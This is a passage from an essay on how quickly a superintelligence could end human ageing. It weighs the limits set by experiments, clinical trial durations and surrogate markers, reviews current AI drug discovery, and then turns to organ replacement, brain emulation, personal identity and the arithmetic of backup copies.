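| Mouse | No working receptor for growth hormone | Roughly 20–50% longer |
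| Human | No working receptor for growth hormone | No clear increase |

The human evidence comes mainly from people in Ecuador with Laron syndrome, who are very short because their cells do not respond to growth hormone. A study published in 2011 found that they hardly ever developed cancer or diabetes. But they did not live noticeably longer than their relatives, partly because many died from accidents, alcohol and seizures. The condition could still lengthen life modestly, but a gain as large as the one seen in mice should have been easier to notice.

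The pattern is similar for eating less, which can lengthen the lives of rats and mice by a third or more. In two long American studies of rhesus monkeys, which can live for about 40 years, monkeys on reduced diets were healthier, but they lived longer in only one. The comparison monkeys in the other study ate better food, and less of it, than those in the study that found longer lives, which may have left less room for improvement.

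In 2005 Aubrey de Grey, usually an optimist, gave an evolutionary reason why eating less should extend life proportionally less in people than in mice. Animals probably evolved to delay ageing when food is short so that they can breed after a famine ends. Famines last about as long for people as for mice, so the response should add a similar amount of time in both, and an extra year is a much larger share of a mouse's life. De Grey estimated that eating less, or taking drugs that imitate its effects, would add only two or three years to a human life.

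Humans may also have some of the improvements already. According to National Geographic, only 19 mammal species, 18 bats and the naked mole-rat, live longer for their body size than humans do. Human bodies already repair themselves much better than mouse bodies do, so a drug that corrects a weakness in mice may have little to correct in humans.

Some of the mouse results are also exaggerated. If the untreated mice in an experiment live only 700 days because of poor care or a sickly strain, a drug that extends life by 25% brings the treated mice to 875 days, which is less than the 900 days that healthy mice often live without it. And a treatment that only prevented tumours would lengthen the lives of most laboratory mice considerably but add only about three years to human life expectancy.

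These reasons apply most strongly to drugs that mimic hunger or correct weaknesses peculiar to mice. A treatment that replaced worn-out cells or restored lost epigenetic marks might lose less of its effect in people, because human cells suffer this damage too. But it would have to work for decades without causing cancer, and experiments in mice that live for three years can't test that.

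## Why intelligence does not replace data, experiments and time

No amount of thinking about results in mice can show whether a treatment would cause cancer in people 20 years later. The same difficulty arises throughout research on ageing. Some problems are limited by data, experiments or time, so more thought brings little extra progress. This leaves open whether ageing can be ended, but how quickly a superintelligence could end it depends on how much of the work is thinking.

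Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design and about 11 more months to be authorised. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, the vaccine's designers settled on its sequence on 13 January, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Instant design would have shortened those 342 days by less than 1%. But the two-day design relied on years of earlier research, which a superintelligence might have shortened considerably.

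If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and an AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes up half of the research time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the speed, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up biology tenfold. Unless AI also shortened or avoided some of the experiments, that would require everything except thinking to take up less than a tenth of the research time now.

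Better judgement can avoid many experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 treatments at a time in mice, each test lasts three years, and one candidate in 100 works. The laboratory would need 16 to 17 years on average to find a treatment that works. If an AI picked candidates so well that one in ten worked, the average would fall to about 3.4 years. Testing 200 treatments at a time without better judgement would shorten the wait almost as much. Perfect judgement would reduce it to three years, the length of a single test, and only a shorter test could reduce it further.

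### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

*Thinkism* is a 2008 essay published on The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine. Kelly thought people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves. He imagined it appearing on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which such a machine solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has them assemble into tiny machines a few days later. He used "thinkism" for the underlying belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments would supply the data, but experiments on living things take "calendar time" because a cell's metabolism runs at its own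 speed. A computer model of a cell could run faster, but someone would have to check it against real cells.

Protein folding has since become a test of Kelly's argument, and the result partly counts against it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for a single protein. But AlphaFold relied on earlier experiments, having learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century.

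Reading the literature can also achieve more than Kelly suggested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) tells how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it produced five explanations and ranked the team's answer first. Having that list at the start could have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

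*The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly's restatement of the argument on The Technium, adds that science needs imagination and perseverance, which he expects humans to supply. This addition is less convincing, because software can already propose unusual hypotheses and test them without fatigue. But even a machine with both qualities would have to wait for cells to grow.

Kelly accepted that a superintelligence would speed up science. He concluded only that immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. That is a good argument against a cure within days or months. But it doesn't include an estimate of how many generations, so we can't use it to judge whether a cure would take ten years or 200.

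### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, whose forecast is among the most optimistic, accepts much of this. He even shares one of Kelly's examples, that brilliant physicists learn little about new particles without a collider. Drawing on economics, Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where extra pilots achieve little if there are too few planes. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

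| Limit | Amodei's example | A case from ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow others | A mouse trial that measures lifespan takes about three years |
| Missing data | Physicists have more theories than data to choose between them | Nobody has records of people whose ageing has stopped |
| Complexity | Even a powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | A drug may help one organ and harm another |
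| Constraints from people | Legal requirements slow clinical trials | Healthy volunteers have to agree to take the risk |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No one can recover a memory that has left no trace |

Complexity may matter less for treatment than for prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. But frequent measurement can partly replace long-range prediction. A doctor who examines a patient every month doesn't need a 20-year forecast, provided that the doctor can detect and reverse damage in time.

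Amodei disagrees with Kelly about how long the limits would last. He expects them to constrain intelligence at first, but thinks AI will find ways around many of them, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals. He also argues, contrary to a common view, that AI could produce and improve biological data as well as analyse it, by acting as a "virtual biologist" that runs its own experiments.

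This is a fair reply to Kelly, since a system that runs laboratories does more than think, but it doesn't show how soon the shortcuts would arrive. Someone would have to compare each new method with the slower one before relying on it, and Amodei himself expects that some rounds of experiment will be unavoidable.

### The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, made a blunter case in a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He argues that recent AI succeeded for two reasons that don't carry over to the body (Miller, 2026).

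One obstacle is a lack of data. AI companies trained their systems on billions of real examples of text, images and music, but no comparable collection describes the chemistry of human bodies in detail. Miller guesses that we have about 0.01% of the data needed to cure ageing, but he doesn't explain the figure. His comparison with AI training also fits chatbots better than scientists, who can learn from far fewer examples. Frederick Banting and Charles Best needed only a small number of dogs to show in 1921 that a pancreatic extract could treat diabetes. Biologists also have much more data now, including the genomes and health records of about 500,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank. The more serious gap is that these records all describe people who were ageing, and no data set can contain the results of a treatment that nobody has received.

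Miller's other reason is that feedback on treatments is slow. People can judge a picture or a paragraph in seconds, so developers could quickly correct their models. It may take decades to learn whether a treatment helped, and the treatment could have thousands of side effects. He concludes that there is "no way to rush animal and human clinical trials". He is right about side effects that appear slowly, but a large trial of a very effective drug can be quick.

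One reader replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on chips holding tiny samples of living tissue. Miller objected that nobody has the data required to run them. The reader answered, more convincingly, that the purpose of the experiments was to gather data. Even with trillions of tests, though, choosing which treatments to try would still take judgement, because there are about 41 billion ways to choose four drugs from 1,000 and about 8 trillion ways to choose five, even before varying the doses. Tissue on a chip also lacks most of the organs that a treatment might harm, and running more chips at once doesn't show what happens after 20 years.

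The same reader suggested getting quick results from short-lived animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. These worms live for two or three weeks, so a laboratory could study about 17 lifespans in succession each year, compared with one mouse lifespan every three years. But the body cells of an adult worm don't divide, so worms are almost useless for testing whether a treatment causes cancer. The reader also mentioned zebrafish genetically altered to develop cancer within two to four weeks. These fish could help researchers screen cancer drugs, but their tumours may behave differently from one that takes 30 years to develop. Large gains in short-lived animals have tended to shrink in longer-lived ones, so worms and fish are better for finding candidate treatments than for confirming that they work.

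Simulation would be the most powerful shortcut. The reader proposed modelling the body from its atoms up, and Miller replied that biology spans too many scales, from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. Rough arithmetic supports Miller. A human cell contains about 100 trillion atoms. A computer performing a billion billion calculations a second would take about 270 million years to simulate one cell for one day, even if it needed only one calculation per atom per femtosecond. A computer a billion times faster would still need about 100 days.

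The reader's fallback of using simpler models at larger scales, as weather forecasters do, could work. AlphaFold succeeded without simulating every atom's motion. But forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day, whereas a model that predicts a treatment's effects after 20 years can't be fully tested for 20 years. Correct predictions of shorter-term effects could justify some trust in the model sooner.

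Another reader remarked that most people define a superintelligence as able to solve such problems, or to improve itself until it can. That definition only shifts the doubt to whether anyone will build such a system. The reader accepted that slow experiments might be necessary, but expected them to take a decade at most. Miller thinks that spending the AI industry's budget on longevity research would solve the problem much faster. Money could pay for many more experiments, but neither money nor intelligence can shorten a 20-year follow-up.

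### How long a trial would take

The time needed for a trial depends mainly on how many deaths the researchers have to observe. If half of the participants receive the treatment, the number needed is about

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *HR*)²

*HR* is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both common standards in medicine. For a treatment that halves the death rate, *HR* is 0.5 and *d* is about 65.

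Suppose 10,000 people join, each with an untreated risk of death of 1.5% a year, about that of an American man of 63. The 5,000 untreated people would suffer about 75 deaths a year and the 5,000 treated people about 37.5, for a total of 112.5. The trial would therefore reach 65 deaths in about seven months. Smaller effects take far longer to detect:

| Fall in the death rate | Deaths needed | Time with 10,000 people |
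|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,830 | 20 years |
| 20% | about 630 | 4.7 years |
| 30% | about 250 | 1.9 years |
| 50% | about 65 | 7 months |

These times assume that everyone joins on the same day, that the treatment works at once and that the underlying risk stays the same. But risk would rise as participants aged, which would shorten the longest trial considerably. The pattern supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a superintelligence designed a drug that halved the death rate among people in their sixties, doctors could know within about a year.

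Researchers would not know whether the drug had slowed ageing, since a drug can halve the risk of death at every age while that risk still doubles as quickly as people get older. A treatment that stopped ageing without reversing it would not lower participants' risk at first. Their advantage would appear only as the untreated group aged. With the same 10,000 people, the difference in deaths would take four to five years to become clear.

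Enrolling younger people would make the trial much slower. The ageing curve for American men gives a risk of death of about 0.09% a year at age 30, or nine deaths a year among 10,000 people. Even if ageing caused all of those deaths, a trial of a treatment that stopped it completely would take about 11 years to show a clear difference. Enrolling a million people would cut this to under three years. But the participants would then be only 33, and finding out directly whether their risk stayed flat until 60 would take 30 years from enrolment, however many people joined.

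Delayed harm presents the same problem. If none of 5,000 treated people develops a particular cancer in the first year, researchers can be 95% confident that the risk in that year was below about three in 5,000, but they have learned nothing directly about the twentieth year. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, then aged 15 to 22. A larger trial in the 1940s could not have revealed those cancers sooner.

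### Markers that could stand in for survival

Researchers could avoid much of this waiting if they had a fast-changing marker that reliably indicated how long people would live. Such a marker has to change when a treatment improves survival and stay the same when it doesn't, so predicting death is not enough. Grey hair, for example, predicts a higher risk of death because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't extend life.

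Cardiologists learned from an American trial in the late 1980s that a drug can improve a marker of risk and still make patients more likely to die. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats. Of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The irregular beats were at least partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair it. The amount of HIV in the blood proved a good marker because the virus drives the disease, and antiviral drugs that lowered it also kept patients alive.

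In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of the requirement, under which the marker must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Two people with the same reading should face the same risk of death even if only one of them took the drug. Few markers meet this standard, because a drug can do harm in ways the marker doesn't measure. For example, an epigenetic clock based on blood cells might show a younger age while a tumour grew in the liver.

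Researchers would want to see a marker of ageing predict changes in survival across several treatments that work in different ways. Nobody can run that test in people yet, because no treatment has been shown to slow human ageing. Once several existed, trials in older people could check the marker against deaths within about five years. Using it to predict how today's 30-year-olds would fare at 70 would still be guesswork.

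Any marker of ageing would become less reliable if a superintelligence used it to choose drugs. If the system searched millions of possible drugs for those that improved a reading most, it would find some that changed the reading without improving health, as hair dye does. Researchers could keep several markers secret from the system and check whether those improved too. They could also test abilities that matter in themselves, such as memory, strength and resistance to infection. These precautions would make a false result less likely, but researchers would still have to count deaths to find out whether a drug extended life.

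### What AI has done in biology

AI-designed drugs have reached patients, with mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

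Another company, Recursion, used AI to analyse images of cells and identified REC-994 as a possible treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. After a year, the malformations appeared to have shrunk on scans of patients on the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion stopped developing the drug in 2025. The company had needed patients and time to discover that the drug didn't work well enough.

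The result closest to rejuvenation came from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, in August 2025. They used a specialised language model to redesign two of the four proteins that return adult cells to an embryonic state. Cells in a dish given the new versions produced signs of reprogramming at more than 50 times the usual level. This is a striking gain in protein design, but it does not show that partial reprogramming is safer, because a stronger push towards the embryonic state could also make cells lose their identity more easily.

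Researchers are also training "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell will respond to a change such as switching off a gene. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several such models and found that none predicted the effects of genetic changes better than very simple statistical methods. Newer models may outperform those methods, but a virtual cell would still leave out the interactions between organs that make whole-body treatments risky.

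Co-Scientist has helped to choose existing drugs for new uses. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted one to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind reports that he selected two candidates and the AI selected three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. Five drugs are too few to prove that the AI has better judgement, but help of this kind reduces the number of wasted experiments.

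Automated laboratories could supply more experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an AI model had directed a robotic laboratory in testing about 36,000 different mixtures for making proteins outside cells, and had cut the cost by 40%. That task suits robots because each mixture gives a measurable result quickly. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, as saying that laboratories can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Hall adds that the data needed to train models of more complex experiments is hard to obtain.

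### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in biomedicine, and has solved well-known open problems there. A computer can check a formal proof without laboratory experiments or clinical trials. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts fields where checking a candidate costs almost nothing with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still be very useful to a mathematician if a computer discards the errors, but a doctor can't try 1,000 treatments on a patient to find the one that works.

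*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When the researchers had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. AI's success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it can reason, but weaker evidence that it will soon cure ageing.

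Scientists already report having more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

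Discovery can speed up even as the queue of ideas to test gets longer. If AI improves the ideas that are tested first, the same number of experiments will produce more discoveries. If it mainly adds plausible but wrong ideas, scientists will have the extra work of choosing between them. The survey provides some evidence of extra work, since 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

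Anthropic's economists have tried to estimate how much faster research could become. For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and colleagues classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI system. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that collecting data takes 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of the sessions. In the economists' scenarios, present AI roughly doubles output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step raises it up to 16-fold.

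The gains are smaller in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the difference. A 16-fold speed-up is possible only if physical work takes up no more than about 6% of the time. If it took up 30%, faster thinking could speed up the whole process by at most a little over threefold.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the academic scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more optimistic about AI than the average scientist. Their expectation is also compatible with the backlog, because a threefold speed-up would be enormous by historical standards but still well short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up.

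### Which limits could loosen

Kapoor and colleagues ask whether testing could become faster, a question often ignored by people who point out that clinical trials take years. Better trial design helps. The British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, against a shared control group. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or ventilators. Trials of ageing treatments could use the same design.

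More robots would relieve shortages of laboratory staff, especially in chemistry and cell culture. A superintelligence might also design robots that could look after laboratory animals, or tissue models good enough to replace some of those animals. Cells would still need time to divide, but many experiments are now delayed by a lack of people, equipment or funding, and those delays could shrink a great deal.

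Changing the approval rules would save time at the end of the process. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. American regulators approve drugs for particular diseases and have no established route for a drug that treats ageing itself. Creating such a route could make large trials more attractive to companies. Miller is right that gathering detailed data from millions of people would require their consent, and a few early deaths could turn the public against the whole project. In 1999 the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in an American gene therapy trial, set the field back for years.

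With all of these improvements, a superintelligence that already had an excellent drug might need six months to make it and test the first doses, seven months to show that it halved the death rate in people in their sixties, and a few more months for review. Patients could have it in about a year and a half. Finding the drug could take much longer, as could developing the many separate treatments probably needed to end ageing.

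No improvement in design, equipment or rules can produce 20 years of direct evidence in less than 20 years. But people don't always need that evidence before trying a treatment. A man of 85 has about six years left on average, so he has little reason to wait for it, whereas a healthy 30-year-old loses little by waiting. If older patients tried treatments first, their medical records would gradually supply much of the evidence that younger people needed.

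## Replacing or copying the body, and how long even copies could last

People might also get round the limits on repair by replacing worn-out parts of the body or moving the mind out of it. In Efimov and colleagues' model of mutations, someone who received a new heart, liver and lungs whenever the old ones failed would still have their original brain, which would last a median of 198 years.

### Replacing or repairing the parts

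Surgeons already transplant hearts, livers, lungs and kidneys. Doing this for everyone would require far more organs, preferably grown from each patient's own cells so the immune system would accept them, and operations safe enough to repeat many times. But replacing a person's whole brain would destroy every memory stored in it.

The neuroscientist Jean Hébert therefore proposes replacing the cortex a little at a time with young tissue. He draws on cases of slow-growing brain tumours. A stroke that destroys a language area can take away speech overnight, but patients often keep talking while a tumour invades the same area over several years, because other tissue takes over its function.

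Replacing the cortex in 100 pieces over 20 years would require an operation about every ten weeks, each replacing some 160 million neurons. If each operation carried a 1% risk of death, 63% of patients would die before completing the treatment. To keep the total risk to 5%, the risk per operation would have to be about one in 2,000. The new tissue would also have to take on the functions of the old, and detailed memories might not transfer at all.

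Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, has designed machines on paper that would repair cells from the inside. In 2007 he described the "chromallocyte", a robot about five thousandths of a millimetre long. It would enter a cell, take out the chromosomes and install a new set made from a corrected copy of the patient's genome. This would remove all the mutations in the cell's chromosomes without having to find and edit each one. Freitas calculated that a trillion of these robots, with a total volume of 69 cubic centimetres, could treat all 250 billion main cells of a liver in about seven hours. At the power he gave for each robot, a trillion running together would release 50 to 200 watts inside one organ, compared with about 100 watts from a whole resting body.

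Building the machines would be harder than cooling them. Another of Freitas's designs, an artificial red blood cell, contains about 18 billion atoms. Assembling one would take 570 years at one atom per second, or five hours at a million per second. A dose would contain trillions of these cells, so factories would need enormous numbers of assemblers working side by side, and nobody has built an assembler.

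The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the "fingers" of such an assembler would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where a designer wanted them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, replied that cells already build proteins with molecular machines that have no fingers. Cells do show that nature permits molecular manufacturing, but their machines handle soft molecules in water, so they are weaker evidence that anyone could build hard, diamond-like robots.

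Freitas's lifespan estimates depend on the risk of death no longer rising steeply with age. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* cites Freitas's view that preventing 90% of medical problems would raise life expectancy above 500 years, and that preventing 99% would raise it above 1,000. But cutting the risk of death by 90% or 99% would add only about 27 or 53 years if the remaining risk still doubled every eight years. To let people live for centuries, the machines would have to stop every serious kind of damage from building up. They could rebuild lost brain connections only if they had a record of them, and anyone with a complete record might not need the old brain.

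### What whole-brain emulation would require

Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, means running a person's mind on a computer from a detailed scan of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They assumed that a program would think and behave like the person if it reproduced the brain at some level of detail between single molecules and whole regions, even if nobody understood how it did so. They listed backup copies and "digital immortality" among the possible benefits.

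An emulation differs from a good imitation because it would reproduce the processes inside the brain as well as their results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

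The scan would have to capture about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections, with details as small as 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Laboratories capture this level of detail by fixing a brain with chemicals, cutting it up and photographing the pieces, which destroys it. MRI scans of living people are thousands of times too coarse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The raw images would fill about a billion terabytes.

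Even a perfect map would not show how the brain changes as it learns. Most models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot form new memories. To include learning, scientists would need to know how each type of neuron alters its connections over hours and days, which depends on hormones, sleep and the cell's own genes. They cannot watch this across an intact brain, because the methods with enough resolution kill the tissue. If an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, the error might not show for months. The LessWrong essay compares such an emulation to a person on long-term medication, recognisably similar but with altered moods, memory and personality.

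### Where brain mapping and emulation stand in 2026

The largest complete brain map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map, which Google, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and other collaborators published in September. It covers the brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

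Researchers have also mapped fragments of larger brains. The biggest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The biggest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a whole human brain. Software now does most of the tracing, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for small animals. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

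Emulation lags far behind mapping. In March 2026 a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate drew millions of views, and the chief executive of its maker, Eon Systems, appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed tests of success. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result than the publicity did. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of its neurons steer separate software that engineers had already trained to walk like a fly, and the fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour.

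After the September map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "We have not uploaded flies." The map shows how many connections link two neurons, but leaves out how strong each connection is, how long its signals take and how each cell responds to them. Scientists have to guess these values or fit them to scarce recordings of living brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated it. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons for a few minutes while the worm is held still.

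Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron only a fraction of its real connections. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) therefore considers data a bigger obstacle than hardware.

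Schons guesses that a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of any one person. Kurzweil predicts that people will start backing up their minds in the mid-2040s, which is earlier than Schons's guess for a first emulation, even though copying a particular person's mind would be harder.

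A superintelligence could shorten the wait considerably. The LessWrong essay estimates that it would need about a year, or six months if everything worked the first time, because neurons take months to mature in a dish and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice first. People who died earlier might still be emulated if someone had preserved their brains well enough. In 2018 a team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so that its connections could still be traced under an electron microscope. Nobody knows whether the method also preserves everything else an emulation would need.

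### Would the copy be the same person?

Suppose the technology works perfectly and an emulation wakes up with a dead woman's memories, opinions and sense of humour. Whether she has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined the main answers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

On the bodily view, a later person is you only if enough of your brain has continued to exist as a working organ. Some philosophers require the whole living animal to survive. On the psychological view, a later person is you if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them to you. A woman of 80 may have forgotten being ten, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being ten. The psychological view also needs a rule against branching, because two copies made from one scan are two people and cannot both be the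 person who was scanned.

The views give these answers, assuming that the copying is accurate:

| Case | Bodily view | Psychological view |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons replaced one by one over many years | The person survives, if the new cells join the living brain | The person survives |
| A scan that destroys the brain, followed by an emulation | The person dies and a new being begins | The person survives, if any reliable cause will do |
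| A copy made while the original lives, and the original later dies | The original dies | The original dies, because the copy is a separate person |

Slow replacement looks safest because both views allow it. Parfit used a similar case to challenge the bodily view. In one version, a surgeon replaces a diseased brain with exact duplicates of its parts in 100 operations, 1% at a time. In another, the surgeon removes all the old parts before inserting the same duplicates. The patient ends up with an identical brain either way, but in the first version the new parts work alongside old ones for a while. Parfit doubted that this difference could decide whether the patient survives. A defender of the bodily view can answer that all living things last through gradual change. The bodily view less clearly allows electronic replacements, since the patient would eventually have no living brain.

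Parfit imagined a destructive scan in which a machine records every cell of a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds a replica on Mars. Supporters of the psychological view disagree about whether the traveller survives. Some think the traveller dies, because they accept only the normal cause of memory, a continuing brain. Others accept any reliable cause, so they think the traveller survives.

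In Parfit's next version of the story, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his family. Most people feel that the man on Earth is about to die, whatever happens on Mars. The rule against branching supports this view, but it also implies that the replica is someone else only because the scanner didn't kill the traveller at once. Taken strictly, it even implies that the man on Earth stopped being the traveller when his replica woke up. The American philosopher Robert Nozick avoided that result by arguing that a person continues as their closest successor, which here is the man on Earth.

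Parfit concluded that people mistakenly care about identity when what matters is psychological connection, and that a replica provides nearly all of that connection. He compared the dying man to someone who takes a sleeping pill that erases their memory of the last half-hour of the evening. In both cases, the final stretch is forgotten but the rest of the mental life continues. The comparison works well if the original and the replica overlap for a few days, but much less well if the original lives another 30 years after the scan.

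On the psychological view, a person can therefore escape death through emulation, provided that any reliable cause of psychological continuity is acceptable and no original remains. On the bodily view, emulation never allows this, however accurate the copy, and at best leaves behind someone very similar. On Parfit's own view, emulation avoids most of what is bad about death, even when an original is left to die.

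All of this assumes that an emulation has experiences. The American philosopher John Searle denied that running the right program is enough, comparing it to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, replied with another case of slow replacement, in which chips take over from neurons one at a time and the person's behaviour never changes. He argued that it would be strange for experience to vanish at some particular chip, or to fade without the person noticing. Interviewing an emulation could not settle the matter, because an accurate one would report being conscious whether or not it was.

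This uncertainty affects healthy people more than dying ones. A patient with a week to live gives up only that week by choosing a destructive scan, while a rejuvenated person with Bostrom's average of 1,429 years ahead would risk all of those years on a philosophical theory.

A very long life weakens the psychological link even without copying. If 1% of the remaining direct connections between a person's present and past selves disappeared every year, half would be left after 69 years and about one in 23,000 after 1,000 years. In a 1971 paper, Parfit imagined people with everlasting bodies who would think of their distant pasts as belonging to earlier selves. The chain of overlapping connections would be unbroken, so on the psychological view they would still be the same people, but they might have little in common with who they had been.

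### The arithmetic of backups

For anyone who counts a copy of a person as that person's survival, keeping copies can reduce the risk of death far below that of having a single body. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how many copies it would take to have some chance of lasting forever in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012).

Suppose each copy has a chance µ of destruction every year, independently of the others, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. If there are *N* copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is µ^*N*. With a yearly risk of 1%, that is one in 10,000 for two copies and one in a million for three. The chance of lasting forever is the product of the chances of getting through each year:

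*P* = (1 − µ^*N*(1)) × (1 − µ^*N*(2)) × (1 − µ^*N*(3)) × …

where *N*(*t*) is the number of copies in year *t*. Any fixed number of copies leaves a constant risk, so *P* is zero. The number has to grow, but it can grow extremely slowly. If *N*(*t*) is the logarithm of *t* to some base *a*, the chance of losing every copy in year *t* is

µ^(log_*a* *t*) = *t*^(−ln(1/µ)/ln *a*)

These yearly chances add up to a finite total only if the exponent is below −1, so *a* must be less than 1/µ. For a yearly risk of 1%, someone would have to add another copy before the elapsed time grew 100-fold.

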